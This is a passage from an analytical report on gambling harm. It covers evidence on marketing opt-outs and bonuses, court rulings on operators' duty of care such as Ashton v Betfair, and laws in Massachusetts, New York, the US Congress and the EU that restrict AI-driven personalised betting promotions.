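All three differences were too large to put down to chance. The gap in the number of bets narrowed somewhat over the two weeks, while the gaps in money and harm did not.

The trial measured how much people bet, not how much they lost. Over two weeks, the people who opted out bet about A$72 less each, which would reduce their expected losses by only about A$6 at the British margin of 8.7%. These averages exclude the highest and lowest 10% of responses, so they are a poor guide to the heaviest bettors. Still, a saving of A$6 seems too small to explain a two-thirds reduction in harm. The people who opted out may have made fewer impulsive bets that they would later regret. Knowing they had taken a step to control their gambling may also have affected how they felt about it or what they told the researchers.

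A bigger weakness is that the researchers dropped 151 people, about three-fifths of those they had asked to opt out, because they never sent proof. The people who remained had contacted every betting company they used and collected the evidence, which nobody in the comparison group had to do, so they may have been more organised or keener to cut down.

By a rough calculation, if opting out had no effect, the missing 151 people would need to have bet about A$33 every two days, twice as much as those who sent proof, to produce the whole difference in money bet. That would be a large gap between people who had all volunteered for the same study, and the two groups in the final analysis had similar ages and PGSI scores. Selection probably explains some of the 39% but not all of it. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered a plan for it in advance.

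The trial grew out of a government-commissioned study, *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024). In 4,020 two-day reports from a larger group of bettors, people bet more and reported more harm with each additional message they received. This fits the trial's results but could have another cause, because betting companies told the researchers that they send more messages before weekends and big events, when people also bet more.

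Participants who opted out could still receive marketing from affiliates, which are websites and tipsters that betting companies pay to recruit customers, often with 25% to 40% of those customers' losses. The effect might have been larger if opting out had stopped more of the marketing.

### What a bonus does by itself

About half of the messages the Australian bettors forwarded to the researchers offered an inducement, such as a bonus bet. The opt-out trial cannot separate the effect of these offers from the effect of being reminded to bet. A French laboratory experiment comes closer to separating them.

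For *Impact of Wagering Inducements on the Gambling Behaviors, Cognitions, and Emotions* (2020), Challet-Bouju, Grall-Bronnec and colleagues asked 171 regular online gamblers to gamble with their own money on their usual sites in a quiet hospital room. Partway through, most of them received an unexpected payment of a randomly assigned size.

| Bonus | Average amount staked in the session |
|---|---|
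| None | €17 |
| €10 | €33 |
| €50 | €37 |
| €100 | €37 |
| €200 | €41 |

Only the results for €100 and €200 were statistically significant, but the groups were small and all four results were in the same direction. People who received €200 also reported a greater loss of control. The bonuses had no clear effect on how long people gambled or how much they enjoyed it.

On average, these bonuses would have lost money. A €10 bonus led to €16 in extra stakes, which would earn an operator about €1.40 at an 8.7% margin. An operator could recover the cost only if customers came back for more sessions, or if it gave bonuses mainly to the few people who respond very strongly, as DraftKings tried to do with its uplift model.

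At-risk gamblers, with PGSI scores of 3 to 7, staked nine of the 11 most extreme amounts. This suggests that bonuses may affect them more, but some of those 11 people had received no bonus, and at-risk gamblers staked more in general. The trial found no significant difference in how strongly at-risk and recreational gamblers responded to a bonus, though it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. The researchers also excluded anyone with a PGSI score of 8 or more for their own safety. It therefore remains unproven that people with gambling problems respond more strongly to offers, which is the assumption behind the worst fears about uplift models.

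### Spain's restrictions on marketing

Spain introduced similar limits for the whole country in a 2020 decree that restricted gambling advertising and banned welcome bonuses for new customers. *Impact of Spanish gambling regulations on online gambling behavior and marketing strategies* (2025) used data from before the decree to forecast what would have happened without it, and found that new accounts and the total amount bet were both lower than forecast.

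The amount bet still grew, but more slowly than the earlier trend implied. Deposits rose from €2.19 billion in 2020 to €3.18 billion in 2023, according to Focus Gaming News' *Spanish gambling signups halved after marketing restrictions*. The decree seems to have been much better at keeping new people out than at reducing what existing customers spent. Some of the missing accounts may also have been ones that people would have opened at several sites to collect the bonuses.

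In April 2024 Spain's Supreme Court struck down the ban on welcome bonuses. The number of active players rose by 21.6% that year, and Spain's Ministry of Consumer Affairs pointed to the return of the bonuses. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but one country's figures are not enough to rule out other causes, and the earlier study's forecast depends on the old trend having continued.

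### Whether customers go elsewhere

Kindred warned Parliament that strict rules would send customers to other platforms, including unlicensed ones. If so, its headline figure is misleading in another way, because revenue from high-risk customers would fall when they moved to a competitor.

Some Swedish customers gambled more with other operators after reaching a deposit limit, though this happened less than the industry sometimes implies. In July 2020 the government limited online casino deposits to 5,000 kronor (about $560) a week at each operator. Håkansson, Sundvall and Lyckberg (2022), in *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*, surveyed Svenska Spel customers who had reached the limit. Of the 372 who knew about it, 39% said their total gambling had fallen and 8% said it had risen, but a third had played more online casino games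 with other operators. This was more common among people with moderate or severe gambling problems (42%) than among the others (19%).

In Norway, by contrast, very few of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers said they had played elsewhere after reaching their limit, according to a survey cited in *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data*. Norsk Tipping has a monopoly on most legal gambling in Norway, whereas a Swede can open another licensed app. Spain is trying to stop customers from exceeding their limits by switching operators, without creating a monopoly. Under a decree of June 2026, its deposit limits will apply to a customer's total deposits across all licensed operators, according to Blask's *Spain caps player deposits across all licensed operators* (2026). Previously, someone with three accounts could deposit three times the limit.

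The Norwegian trial of calls measured only gambling with Norsk Tipping. The Australian opt-out trial covered sports and race betting with any company, but not other products such as slot machines or lotteries. The true reductions in gambling may therefore be smaller than reported. The Australian bettors opted out of marketing from every company they used. After a flag, however, an operator stops only its own messages. Most problem gamblers in PwC's survey used more than one site, so they would still get offers from the other sites.

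## Ashton v Betfair and the duty to act on customer data

Phone calls to customers who lose heavily can work, but an operator that never makes them may not have to compensate a customer who comes to harm. On 13 November 2026 the High Court in London dismissed a negligence claim against the British betting company Betfair by the family of Luke Ashton, a customer who took his own life in April 2021. To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm.

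### Luke Ashton's gambling

Ashton was 40 and lived in Leicester with his wife, son and stepdaughter. In 2019 he admitted he had run up debts of £18,000 and had been researching suicide, according to The Irish Times' *Flutter's Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case* (2026). He and his wife paid off the debts. In early 2021 he started gambling heavily with Betfair again, placing large numbers of bets in a way the family's lawyers called "frenetic".

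Betfair put his net outlay between 2012 and 2021 at £22,243. The family claimed £846,478, far more than he had lost, because they were suing over his death. They brought part of the claim under the Fatal Accidents Act, which lets dependants seek compensation for lost financial support.

### What the family argued

The family's lawyers said Betfair had "created or perpetuated the risk of harm" by giving Ashton free bets and other inducements. They also said he had shown multiple indicators of harm, which should have led a member of staff to contact him.

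The first argument was meant to avoid a long line of cases in which English courts had refused to make bookmakers protect adults from their own choices. Those courts are generally more willing to hold a company liable for making a danger worse than for failing to prevent one. If the free bets had worsened Ashton's condition, Betfair would have contributed to the harm.

Betfair replied that the free bets were very small, both in absolute terms and compared with his betting, and unlikely to have had a material effect, according to Newswav's *Betfair 'failed to adequately protect' gambler who took own life*. But the size of a bonus may be a poor guide to its effect. In the French laboratory experiment, people staked almost as much after a €10 bonus as after a €50 one, though neither result was statistically significant.

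### Betfair's defence

Jonathan Hough, Betfair's barrister, argued that the family's case would undermine the principle that adults may make their own decisions, including bad ones. He also said the family could not show that suspending the account would have helped, because Ashton had registered with several other bookmakers and might have gambled just as much with them.

Betfair's psychiatric expert disputed that the suicide was entirely due to gambling, and the company pointed to Covid-19 lockdowns and possible substance misuse. It also said its data suggested Ashton was in control. He had largely avoided betting late at night, had often used tools such as deposit limits, and had never told the company he had a problem.

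The deposit limits are weak evidence that the customer had his gambling under control, since customers in the Åland trial who set a limit unprompted lost more than those who set none. Careful and worried customers can both set limits, so Betfair would have needed to look at what he did afterwards, such as whether he kept raising the limit.

### Why the claim failed

Mr Justice Swift considered two possible duties: a broad one to offer help to any customer who appeared to be a problem gambler, and a narrower one to prevent foreseeable psychiatric injury. He rejected the broad duty. He held that any narrower duty would cover only severe gambling disorder, according to Barrister Magazine's *High Court narrows gambling-operator duty*.

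The family's evidence did not establish either that Ashton had the necessary form of the disorder or that Betfair knew or ought to have known he was at risk of it. Either failure was enough to defeat the claim, so Swift did not have to decide whether Betfair had caused the death or whether Ashton was partly at fault.

The family had also relied on the Gambling Commission's code, which tells operators to look for signs of harm and act on them. They argued that the code created a duty of care, or at least set the standard that a careful operator should meet. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care*, gives Swift's reasons for rejecting both arguments. Andrews writes for the chambers of two of Betfair's barristers, but the account agrees with Barrister Magazine's on the main points:

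- The regulator is concerned with a much wider range of harm than psychiatric injury.
- Section 24(8) of the Gambling Act 2005 provides that a breach of the code "shall not of itself" make anyone liable in civil proceedings.
- The rules are not precise enough for a court to apply in a claim for damages.
- Courts should not take over the regulator's job.

The first of these reasons is persuasive. A regulator can sensibly require a phone call or a pause in marketing on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake does the customer little harm. That does not mean an operator should pay hundreds of thousands of pounds each time it fails to make the call. But as a result, an operator can break the code, cause some of the harm the code exists to prevent, and owe the customer nothing. The Gambling Commission can still penalise the operator, though a penalty may not compensate the customer.

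### The routes left open

Swift left three ways in which a future claimant might succeed.

The operator might owe a duty if it was on notice that a customer had gambling disorder. Andrews describes this as notice of a diagnosis, while Barrister Magazine refers to notice of a "recognised gambling disorder". The difference could matter a good deal because an operator would normally learn of a clinician's diagnosis only if the customer or a relative disclosed it. If notice of the disorder itself were enough, other evidence might count.

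A customer's behaviour might be extreme enough to show a total lack of control. The QuinnBet customer who placed about 7,000 bets in a day might be an example. Many people with serious gambling problems would not show a total lack of control, because they still go to work and stop betting at night.

If a customer asks to self-exclude and the operator agrees but fails to exclude them, the operator may be liable because it took on the responsibility. This is the clearest of the three because it depends on a request and a reply that both sides can produce in court.

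Customers may be unable to recover their losses even if a bookmaker breaks a promise to exclude them. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), William Hill failed to exclude a customer who had asked it to, but the court did not award him his losses because it thought he would have lost the money elsewhere. That assumption will not hold for everyone. Most of the people with gambling problems in the Swedish deposit-limit survey did not report playing more with other operators. But claimants have to prove what they themselves would have done, and a history of accounts with several bookmakers makes that difficult.

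Bethan Lloyd, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, thinks the ruling matters mainly because it narrows when an operator can be held to have known about a disorder (Evans, 2026, *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators*). But the ruling is one High Court judge's decision, and the Court of Appeal could take a different view.

### Gibson: a £1.5 million loss that Betfair did not have to question

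The Court of Appeal could have settled the matter eleven months earlier in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025), but chose not to. Lee Gibson, a landlord with a large property portfolio, lost £1,480,728 on Betfair's exchange between 2009 and 2019 and sued the same company, TSE Malta, to recover most of it.

Gibson's case looked stronger than Ashton's in one respect, because the psychiatrists at the trial agreed that he had a gambling disorder from at least 2015. He had difficulty proving that Betfair knew about it. His VIP manager received regular reports of the five customers in the manager's group who lost the most each day, and knew that Gibson sometimes lost more than £30,000 in a day. But the manager said Gibson always seemed calm and appeared to enjoy his gambling.

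Betfair also repeatedly asked Gibson where his money came from, as part of its money laundering checks. In June 2018, when his losses had reached about £1 million, it suspended his account. According to an internal email, the company was "a long way off" being comfortable with his source of wealth. Gibson sent more information, including details of three houses he had sold, and Betfair reopened the account. When the manager asked Gibson whether he was comfortable with his spending, he said he was.

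The trial judge found that Gibson had hidden his problem, misled Betfair and appeared able to afford his losses, so Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about the problem. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2025.

That is a reasonable finding about what Gibson told Betfair, but it gives a lot of weight to wealth. The trial judge defined problem gambling as gambling that disrupts or damages family, personal or recreational pursuits, and a millionaire's gambling can cause that harm without using up his money. Sky's thresholds had missed RTM because he was too poor to reach them. Gibson repeatedly crossed Betfair's thresholds, but the company believed nothing was wrong, partly because he owned property.

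The trial judge also found that identifying a problem gambler purely by analysing data would have been very hard. The Court of Appeal accepted this for the period in question, but said that whether data analysis can identify one today was "a different issue". The published models can identify a group at higher risk, but can rarely identify an individual with confidence.

According to Cooley's *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers*, the trial judge had ruled that operators have no general duty to protect customers from gambling harm, and that their licence conditions are not part of the contract with the customer. The Court of Appeal declined to decide whether Betfair had owed Gibson a duty of care, because Betfair lacked the necessary knowledge. Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm, lists among its takeaways from the case that operators must intervene when they have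 actual or constructive knowledge of problem gambling, meaning that they knew or ought to have known about it. This is a fair warning about licence conditions, but the Court of Appeal did not hold that customers could sue an operator for failing to intervene.

Gibson also argued, without relying on a duty of care, that any breach of Betfair's licence conditions made his bets void, so the company had to return his money. The court rejected this too. Accepting it would have let any losing gambler reclaim their stakes because of a breach unrelated to them, and could have cost winners their winnings.

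### American courts and the duty of care

American courts have been at least as reluctant to impose such a duty. In March 2026, Judge Joseph Leeson of the federal court in Philadelphia dismissed a proposed class action against DraftKings, according to Legal Newsline's *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules*. The customers alleged that the company built profiles of gamblers from their personal, financial and betting data, then used the profiles to extract as much money from them as possible.

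Leeson held that DraftKings owed compulsive gamblers no duty of care, and that any decision to create one was best left to the state legislature. He was applying Pennsylvania law, so he had to predict what the state's supreme court would do. A federal court had ruled in 2013 that casinos had no such duty. In 2025 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, reached the same conclusion in a New Jersey case. Leeson also noted that Pennsylvania's legislature had regulated online betting closely without giving customers this protection.

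Swift had reasoned similarly about the Gambling Act. In both countries, detailed regulation made judges less willing to let customers sue, which is defensible only if the regulator enforces its rules.

One of the Pennsylvania plaintiffs, Avi Setton, said he lost more than $350,000 over four years before DraftKings closed his account, and that he had asked it to close the account years earlier. If he did and DraftKings agreed, he might have had a better case in England, under the broken-promise route.

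### The product-liability suits

Lawyers in the United States have also brought product-liability suits, which do not depend on what a company knew about any one customer. These suits treat a betting app, or part of it, as a defective product. The Public Health Advocacy Institute, a legal group based at Northeastern University's law school in Boston, is among those that brought such suits over online betting in 2026.

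In a design case, an American court generally asks whether the product was unreasonably dangerous, often by comparing it with a safer design the maker could have used. In DraftKings' app, the amounts on the quick-deposit buttons Pearson saw grew with his deposits and shrank again after his three-day break. A plaintiff could argue that the buttons with larger amounts were a dangerous design and that the company already had a safer one.

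| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company fail in a duty to this customer? | Was the design unreasonably dangerous? |
| Relevant knowledge | What the company knew or should have known about the customer | What the maker could foresee about users in general |
| Main difficulty | Courts have refused to recognise a duty | Courts may not accept that there is a "product" |

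The last difficulty is serious. The Pennsylvania plaintiffs also made a product claim, which Leeson dismissed because DraftKings' app, VIP programme and promotions did not together form a single product. A suit about one feature of an app might avoid that objection, but it would leave out the hosts and bonuses that customers often blame. The plaintiff would still have to show that the feature caused the losses.

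### A Swedish court that treated data as knowledge

The Swedish Supreme Court (2025) took a very different approach to what an operator knows about a customer. The customer, identified as P.L., played online slots from 2009 to 2014 with BML Group, which runs the Betsson brand. BML made him a VIP in January 2012. He staked nearly €15 million in total and lost nearly 8 million kronor. He then asked BML to block him, and was diagnosed with gambling addiction two months later.

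P.L. relied on a section of Sweden's Contracts Act that stops a company from enforcing an agreement if it knew of circumstances that made enforcement unfair. P.L. won even though this test was, as written, harder to meet than Gibson's, since it was not enough that the company should have known.

The court reasoned that when a company collects data on individual customers and uses it to make or support automated decisions about offers, it must normally be treated as knowing what that data shows, even if no employee has looked at it. BML's records showed that P.L. gambled large sums, played a conspicuous number of games a day, raised his stakes over time and deposited several times a day to win back losses. The court therefore held that BML had known about his serious gambling problems from the time he became a VIP. It had to return the €527,395 he had lost since then.

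The court found that BML did not know P.L. met the criteria for addiction. Most of those criteria concern effects on a person's life, such as lying to relatives or losing a job, and the betting data gave no direct information about them. Under Andrews's reading of *Ashton*, an English court might have ruled for BML on that basis, unless P.L.'s behaviour was extreme enough to show a total lack of control.

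The case has limits as a precedent. It concerned the return of money under a contract, and the court refused to award damages for mental suffering. BML had also marketed to P.L. intrusively, and no operator had a Swedish licence for online slots at the time. A licensed company that sent fewer offers might have won.

### Does a detection model increase legal risk?

If a company is liable only for what it knows, it may lower its legal risk by not looking for signs of harm. Suppose a model's output suggests that a profitable customer has lost control. The operator can step in and give up the revenue, or do nothing and leave a record for the customer's lawyers to find. Betway's 104 alerts about Customer B are the kind of record a company would not want to explain. Without the model, the operator could have kept the revenue and truthfully told a court that it did not know.

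*Ashton* makes this risk smaller than it sounds, because an ordinary flag falls far short of notice of a severe disorder. In the earlier example of 10,000 customers, only 8% of the people the model flagged had a gambling problem of any kind. A court is unlikely to treat an 8% chance as knowledge. The risk is greater for the few customers with extreme scores, particularly if staff have reviewed their accounts and agreed with the scores.

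A model can also help an operator in court. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so an operator that flags a customer, phones them and stops sending them promotions has a good defence to a later claim. An operator is at legal risk if it detects a problem and then ignores it, which gives a company that doesn't intend to act a reason not to look for problem gambling.

Constructive knowledge is supposed to remove an operator's reason not to look for problem gambling, because a court can treat a careless operator as if it had spotted what a careful one would have. As more companies adopt detection software, it also becomes harder to argue that a careful operator would have seen nothing. But after *Ashton*, the principle will rarely help claimants. They have to show that better monitoring would have revealed a severe disorder or a total loss of control, and most people in trouble never look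 that bad in their account data. The reasoning is also somewhat circular, since Swift rejected a wider duty partly because operators find it difficult to identify customers at risk, and without the duty they have less reason to get better at it.

In Britain, licensing duties matter more than the risk of lawsuits. The Gambling Commission has required operators to monitor indicators of harm since 2022, so they cannot lawfully stop looking for them. Betway paid £11.6 million for failures that included ignoring such signs, while Ashton's family and Gibson recovered nothing. Giving up detection would therefore expose a British operator to a much greater risk than the lawsuits it was trying to avoid. The risk of lawsuits is more likely to affect how an operator detects harm, since a high threshold produces fewer warnings for it to act on or explain.

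The American rulings create a different incentive. Where a company has no duty of care, what it knows about a customer makes little difference to a negligence claim, so building a detection model adds almost no legal risk and neither does failing to build one. Fear of such claims is therefore not an obvious explanation for DraftKings' decision to shelve its models, which Kalani said was because the approach was not evidence-based. Product liability could change these incentives, because a working model might show that a safer design was possible, and that could be used against a company that had built one and shelved it. Internal research showing that an app harms people could be used the same way, so product liability could also discourage companies from studying harm.

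The Swedish rule does the most to stop operators from benefiting from not knowing about harm, because it ties knowledge to the commercial use of data. An operator that uses betting records to choose its offers cannot protect itself by not searching the same records for harm. It could stop using them for marketing, but it would lose revenue.

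## Laws aimed at the algorithms: Massachusetts, the SAFE Bet Act and the EU AI Act

Lawsuits over gambling losses usually depend on what a company knew about one customer. Some regulators and legislators are instead writing rules for the software used to choose who gets an offer. Massachusetts has had such a rule since 2023, New York has proposed a stricter one, and a bill in Congress would restrict AI in sports betting nationwide. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, might also cover the most harmful gambling offers.

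### What the Massachusetts rules ban

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission, which regulates sports betting in DraftKings' home state, approved data privacy rules in August 2023. They took effect on 1 September, according to the law firm Hunton's *Massachusetts Sports Wagering and Data Privacy Regulations Take Effect*.

Under the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 257.00*, sportsbooks may use customers' data to run and advertise their service. But they may not use it to "promote or encourage specific wagers or promotional offers" based on:

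- a period when the customer stopped using the app
- bets made by people the customer knows
- the customer's communications with anyone other than the operator
- the customer's actual or predicted income, debt, occupation or medical condition
- the customer's use of deposit limits, breaks or other responsible gambling tools
- any algorithm, machine learning or similar system that the operator or its supplier knows or reasonably expects "to make the gaming platform more addictive"

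The first item rules out offers like the ones Sky used to "win back" customers who had stopped gambling. The last is the only one aimed at machine learning, and it is the hardest to apply. The rules do not define "addictive", and nothing on the list mentions losses, deposits or a customer's predicted response to a bonus. An operator could therefore use an elasticity score like DraftKings' unless the commission showed that the company knew, or should have expected, that the score would make betting more addictive. A company that had never tested for this effect could say it did not expect it.

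The item on responsible gambling tools also leaves a gap. DraftKings sent the ProPublica reporter Jake Pearson a promotion half an hour after he set limits on his account. In Massachusetts, the company could not have used those limits as a reason to pick him for the promotion, but it could still have sent him one that went to everyone.

The rules also require sportsbooks to analyse customers' behaviour to develop ways of helping problem gamblers. Every six months, sportsbooks must report to the commission on the trends they see and what they are doing about addictive behaviour. The rules set no thresholds, and an operator could arguably comply with general programmes that don't score individual customers.

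Customers can ask how an operator uses their data and request a copy, as RTM did in Britain.

### How the commission has enforced its rules

The commission's Investigations and Enforcement Bureau enforces the data rules, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Operators that break them can be fined or lose their licence. But the commission's best-known penalties against sportsbooks concern other matters.

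The Massachusetts Gaming Commission fined DraftKings $450,000, then its largest penalty for a sports betting violation, for letting 218 customers bet with money from credit cards (Boston 25 News' *DraftKings fined $450,000 for credit card wagers*). The bets came to only $83,668, but DraftKings had twice told the commission that the problem was fixed when it was not. In March 2026 the commission fined five sportsbooks a total of $80,500, mostly for offering bets the state does not allow, according to ReadWrite's *Massachusetts fines five sportsbooks $80.5K for violations*.

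These violations are easy to prove because banned bets appear in the records. Proving a breach of the rule on addictive algorithms would require investigators to understand what a model does and what the company expected it to do.

There is also reason to doubt that the commission was monitoring operators closely. The state auditor criticised its oversight of sports betting marketing in 2025. In October 2026, three years after the rules took effect, the commission was still asking operators whether they used AI in marketing. Their six-monthly reports had apparently not made this clear.

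The industry had expected the rules to have a much larger effect. When the commission approved them, one critic said they would substantially inhibit the way operators work in every other state and reduce tax revenue, according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Approves Sports-Betting Data Privacy Regulation*. He argued that customers would gain little because they could already opt out.

### The inquiry after the DraftKings report

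The commission's chair, Jordan Maynard, announced a review of sportsbooks' use of AI on 24 September 2026, five days after The New York Times described DraftKings' promotion model. On 9 October the commission sent a questionnaire to all seven licensed mobile sportsbooks, with answers due by 3 November.

Operators had to identify each system they use for promotions, explain what data it uses and state whether it makes decisions about individuals. An operator that claims signs of harm do not make a customer more likely to get an offer must describe the controls that prevent this, ReadWrite reports. This requirement is useful because DraftKings' denials leave the question open. The commission also asked whether operators can explain why a particular customer received a particular offer, and it plans to interview their staff.

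The questionnaire does not establish that anyone broke the rules. The companies describe their own systems in their answers, so the commission would need to check those answers against marketing records.

A spokesperson for the Massachusetts attorney general said the allegations raised serious concerns. New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, warned that her office was ready to act against companies that break the state's gambling rules to exploit customers, according to ProPublica's *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings, Other Sports*. Maryland's governor called for a ban on using algorithms to identify and target people who show patterns of problem gambling. Maine's regulator said it was monitoring the issue but had no rules on AI in betting, ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* reports.

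### Vest v. DraftKings

Daniel Vest, a West Virginia customer, sued DraftKings in the federal court in Boston on 30 September 2026. His complaint takes most of its account of the model from the Times investigation. It alleges that the elasticity score also used a separate model's estimate of how likely each customer was to stop gambling (Levine (2026), in *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions*). If so, the system may not have reliably distinguished a bored customer from one who was trying to quit.

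Vest's main argument rests on DraftKings' privacy notices. Under the heading "Responsible Play", the company tells customers that it "may use" their information "to assess whether you are responsibly playing". Vest argues that customers accepted this as part of the bargain, and that DraftKings used the data for the opposite purpose.

This argument has the advantage of not requiring a general duty to protect gamblers, which American courts have refused to recognise. Its weakness is that the word "may" allowed DraftKings to check on customers without clearly promising to do so. The quoted passage also does not rule out using the same data for marketing.

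Vest also alleges that DraftKings broke Massachusetts law by not telling customers that it used AI in this way, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI Gambling Promotions Lawsuit*. This argument looks stronger because it does not depend on inferring a promise from the privacy notice. He would probably still have to show that the omission mattered to customers and cost them money.

Another case shows that Massachusetts consumer law can apply to gambling promotions. In February 2026 a state judge let most of a lawsuit over DraftKings' "$1,000 Deposit Bonus" proceed towards trial. To get the full bonus, customers had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days, according to *PHAI Prevails in Motion for Summary Judgment Ruling Against DraftKings* (2026) by the Public Health Advocacy Institute, which represents the plaintiffs. At an 8.7% margin, customers could expect to lose $2,175 on those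 bets, more than twice the value of the bonus. But the judge rejected a smaller claim, closer to Vest's complaint, about misuse of the plaintiffs' personal information.

Vest wants to represent customers nationwide whom the model flagged or who received promotions based on it. Only DraftKings' records can show who they are. He is asking for damages, the return of money that customers paid after DraftKings targeted them, and an order to stop the practice.

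As in RTM's case, customers' total losses would overstate the harm. The complaint alleges that a higher score from DraftKings' model meant the company expected the customer to lose more for each promotion it offered. If so, the scores could provide a rough estimate of the extra losses across the whole group, though they would be far less reliable for any one person.

DraftKings denies the allegations and says it will defend itself vigorously. The court has not certified a class or ruled on the claims.

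### New York's proposed ban

In March 2026 New York's gaming commission published draft rules that would bar sportsbooks from using AI to offer "personalized promotions or suggested wagers", as ReadWrite's *New York's Hochul proposes stricter youth online gambling rules* (2026) reports. The commission took comments until mid-May, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Protecting New Yorkers From Gambling Harms* (2026), and formally proposed revised rules in October.

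That version is much broader than the Massachusetts rule. It would bar sportsbooks and their suppliers from using AI, algorithmic profiling or other automated tools to analyse customers' data and tailor promotions, bonuses, odds, betting limits or messages (ReadWrite's *New York Sportsbook AI Rules* (2026)). The commission would not have to show that a system was addictive.

The rule makes an exception for customers who consent, but the scope of that exception is unclear. If ticking a box when opening an account counts as consent, most people will probably tick it, and operators will be able to carry on much as before. Massachusetts requires a separate and conspicuous agreement when an operator wants to use data for purposes beyond those the state's rules allow. New York could require the same for this exception.

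A second New York proposal would make sportsbooks check in with customers who cross thresholds like New Jersey's. Those include depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours or betting more than $1 million in 90 days, according to ProPublica's *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*. Someone who bet $1 million at an 8.7% margin would expect to lose $87,000 in three months. DraftKings says it already follows New Jersey's thresholds, and Pearson's test never triggered a review.

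Brianne Doura-Schawohl, who lobbies for gambling reform, said such rules give only the appearance of reform. That is a fair criticism of the two thresholds but too harsh on the AI proposal, which would force operators to change how they choose promotions. The March draft also listed repeated cancelled withdrawals and sudden spikes in betting as triggers. These would be more useful because they don't require a customer to be rich.

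Both proposals were open for 60 days of public comment, and the commission has not set a date for a final vote.

### The SAFE Bet Act

Two Democrats, Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal, sponsor the SAFE Bet Act. Northeastern Law Magazine's *Public Health Advocacy Institute Class Action Against DraftKings Advances* describes it as the first federal initiative to address the effects of mobile sports betting on public health. The bill would let states allow sports betting only if they met federal standards on advertising, affordability and AI. Sportsbooks could not use AI to track an individual's bets, create offers for individual customers or design products such as microbets.

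Tonko and Blumenthal introduced the bill in 2024 and again in March 2025, but Congress has not passed it. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will have to introduce it a third time. State rules are therefore likely to take effect sooner.

### Whether Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers gambling offers

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Two of its bans could apply to gambling, and both carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

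The first covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. In both cases, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and must cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Financial and psychological harm both count, as does harm that builds up over time.

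The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, indicate how regulators are likely to interpret it. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which can include personalised advertising if it is transparent and respects people's choices. A free bet with clear terms would usually count as lawful persuasion, even if software chose who received it.

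The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is a better fit, but the Act does not list addiction as a vulnerability. A lawyer could try to bring a problem gambler within it in two ways:

- **Disability.** The Act borrows a definition from EU accessibility law that includes long-term mental impairments. A severe gambling disorder might qualify, but many gambling problems are milder or come and go.
- **Economic situation.** The guidelines accept that this can include temporary circumstances such as being over-indebted. A model that sought out people in debt and offered them bonuses would be at serious risk of breaking the law.

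An uplift model is a harder case because it may favour indebted customers without using any data on debt. The company could argue that it exploited their responsiveness to offers, not their debts. A regulator could reply that the Act covers effects as well as aims, and one of the guidelines' examples supports a broad reading. In that example, a game uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. But children are vulnerable because of their age, which a company can check, while most gambling customers are adults whose vulnerability it would have to infer.

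Article 5 therefore probably covers some extreme cases and leaves most personalised gambling offers alone. National gambling laws will matter more for ordinary promotions.

### Three kinds of rule applied to one offer

Suppose a customer deposits four times in one evening, loses $900 and then sets a deposit limit. The next morning the sportsbook's software predicts that a $50 bonus bet will bring the customer back, and it sends one by text message.

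| Kind of rule | Examples | Is the text illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a purpose | Massachusetts' rule on addictive algorithms, Maryland governor's plan | Only if the company aimed to exploit problem gambling, or knew or expected that its system would make betting more addictive |
| Ban on a technique | New York's proposal, SAFE Bet Act | Yes, because software chose the offer for this customer |
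| Risk overrides marketing | British rules, Ohio's proposal | Yes, if the losses or the new limit trigger a stop |

**Banning a purpose**, such as targeting customers who are losing, addresses the worst conduct, but a company can cause the same harm without intending it. In Louisiana, DraftKings' co-founder Paul Liberman argued that many customers lose over time, so targeting losers would not be useful (ReadWrite's *DraftKings Louisiana Sports-Betting Extension*). He has a point, and a ban on targeting them would achieve little, because a company that wants more revenue would rather find people who bet more after an offer, whether or not they have lost recently.

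A regulator would need internal documents to prove a company's intent. It could more easily measure the effect of offers by requiring the company to withhold them from a random group of customers, then comparing how many people in each group later self-exclude.

**Banning a technique** avoids arguments about intention, but also stops harmless offers, such as a free bet on a customer's favourite team. The ban wouldn't cover the same $50 text if the company sent it to everyone. It might also not cover an offer from a VIP host who chose the customer personally, like the host who gave Pearson $1,250 in credit.

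Under a law that restricts only "artificial intelligence", an employee could still use a spreadsheet to sort customers by last week's losses and send bonuses to those who lost the most. New York's wording is better because it includes other automated tools, though a company could still argue that the employee made the decision.

Compliance is fairly easy to test. The regulator could open accounts, bet differently on each and see whether the offers differ. It could also check whether real customers with different betting records received different promotions on the same day. The regulator should do both, because test accounts alone might miss differences that appear only after months of betting.

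**Letting risk override marketing** means allowing personalised offers until a customer shows signs of trouble. Ohio's proposal would stop direct marketing for 48 hours after a customer starts using a responsible gambling tool or changes its settings. It would have blocked the text in this example and the promotions Pearson received after setting his limits.

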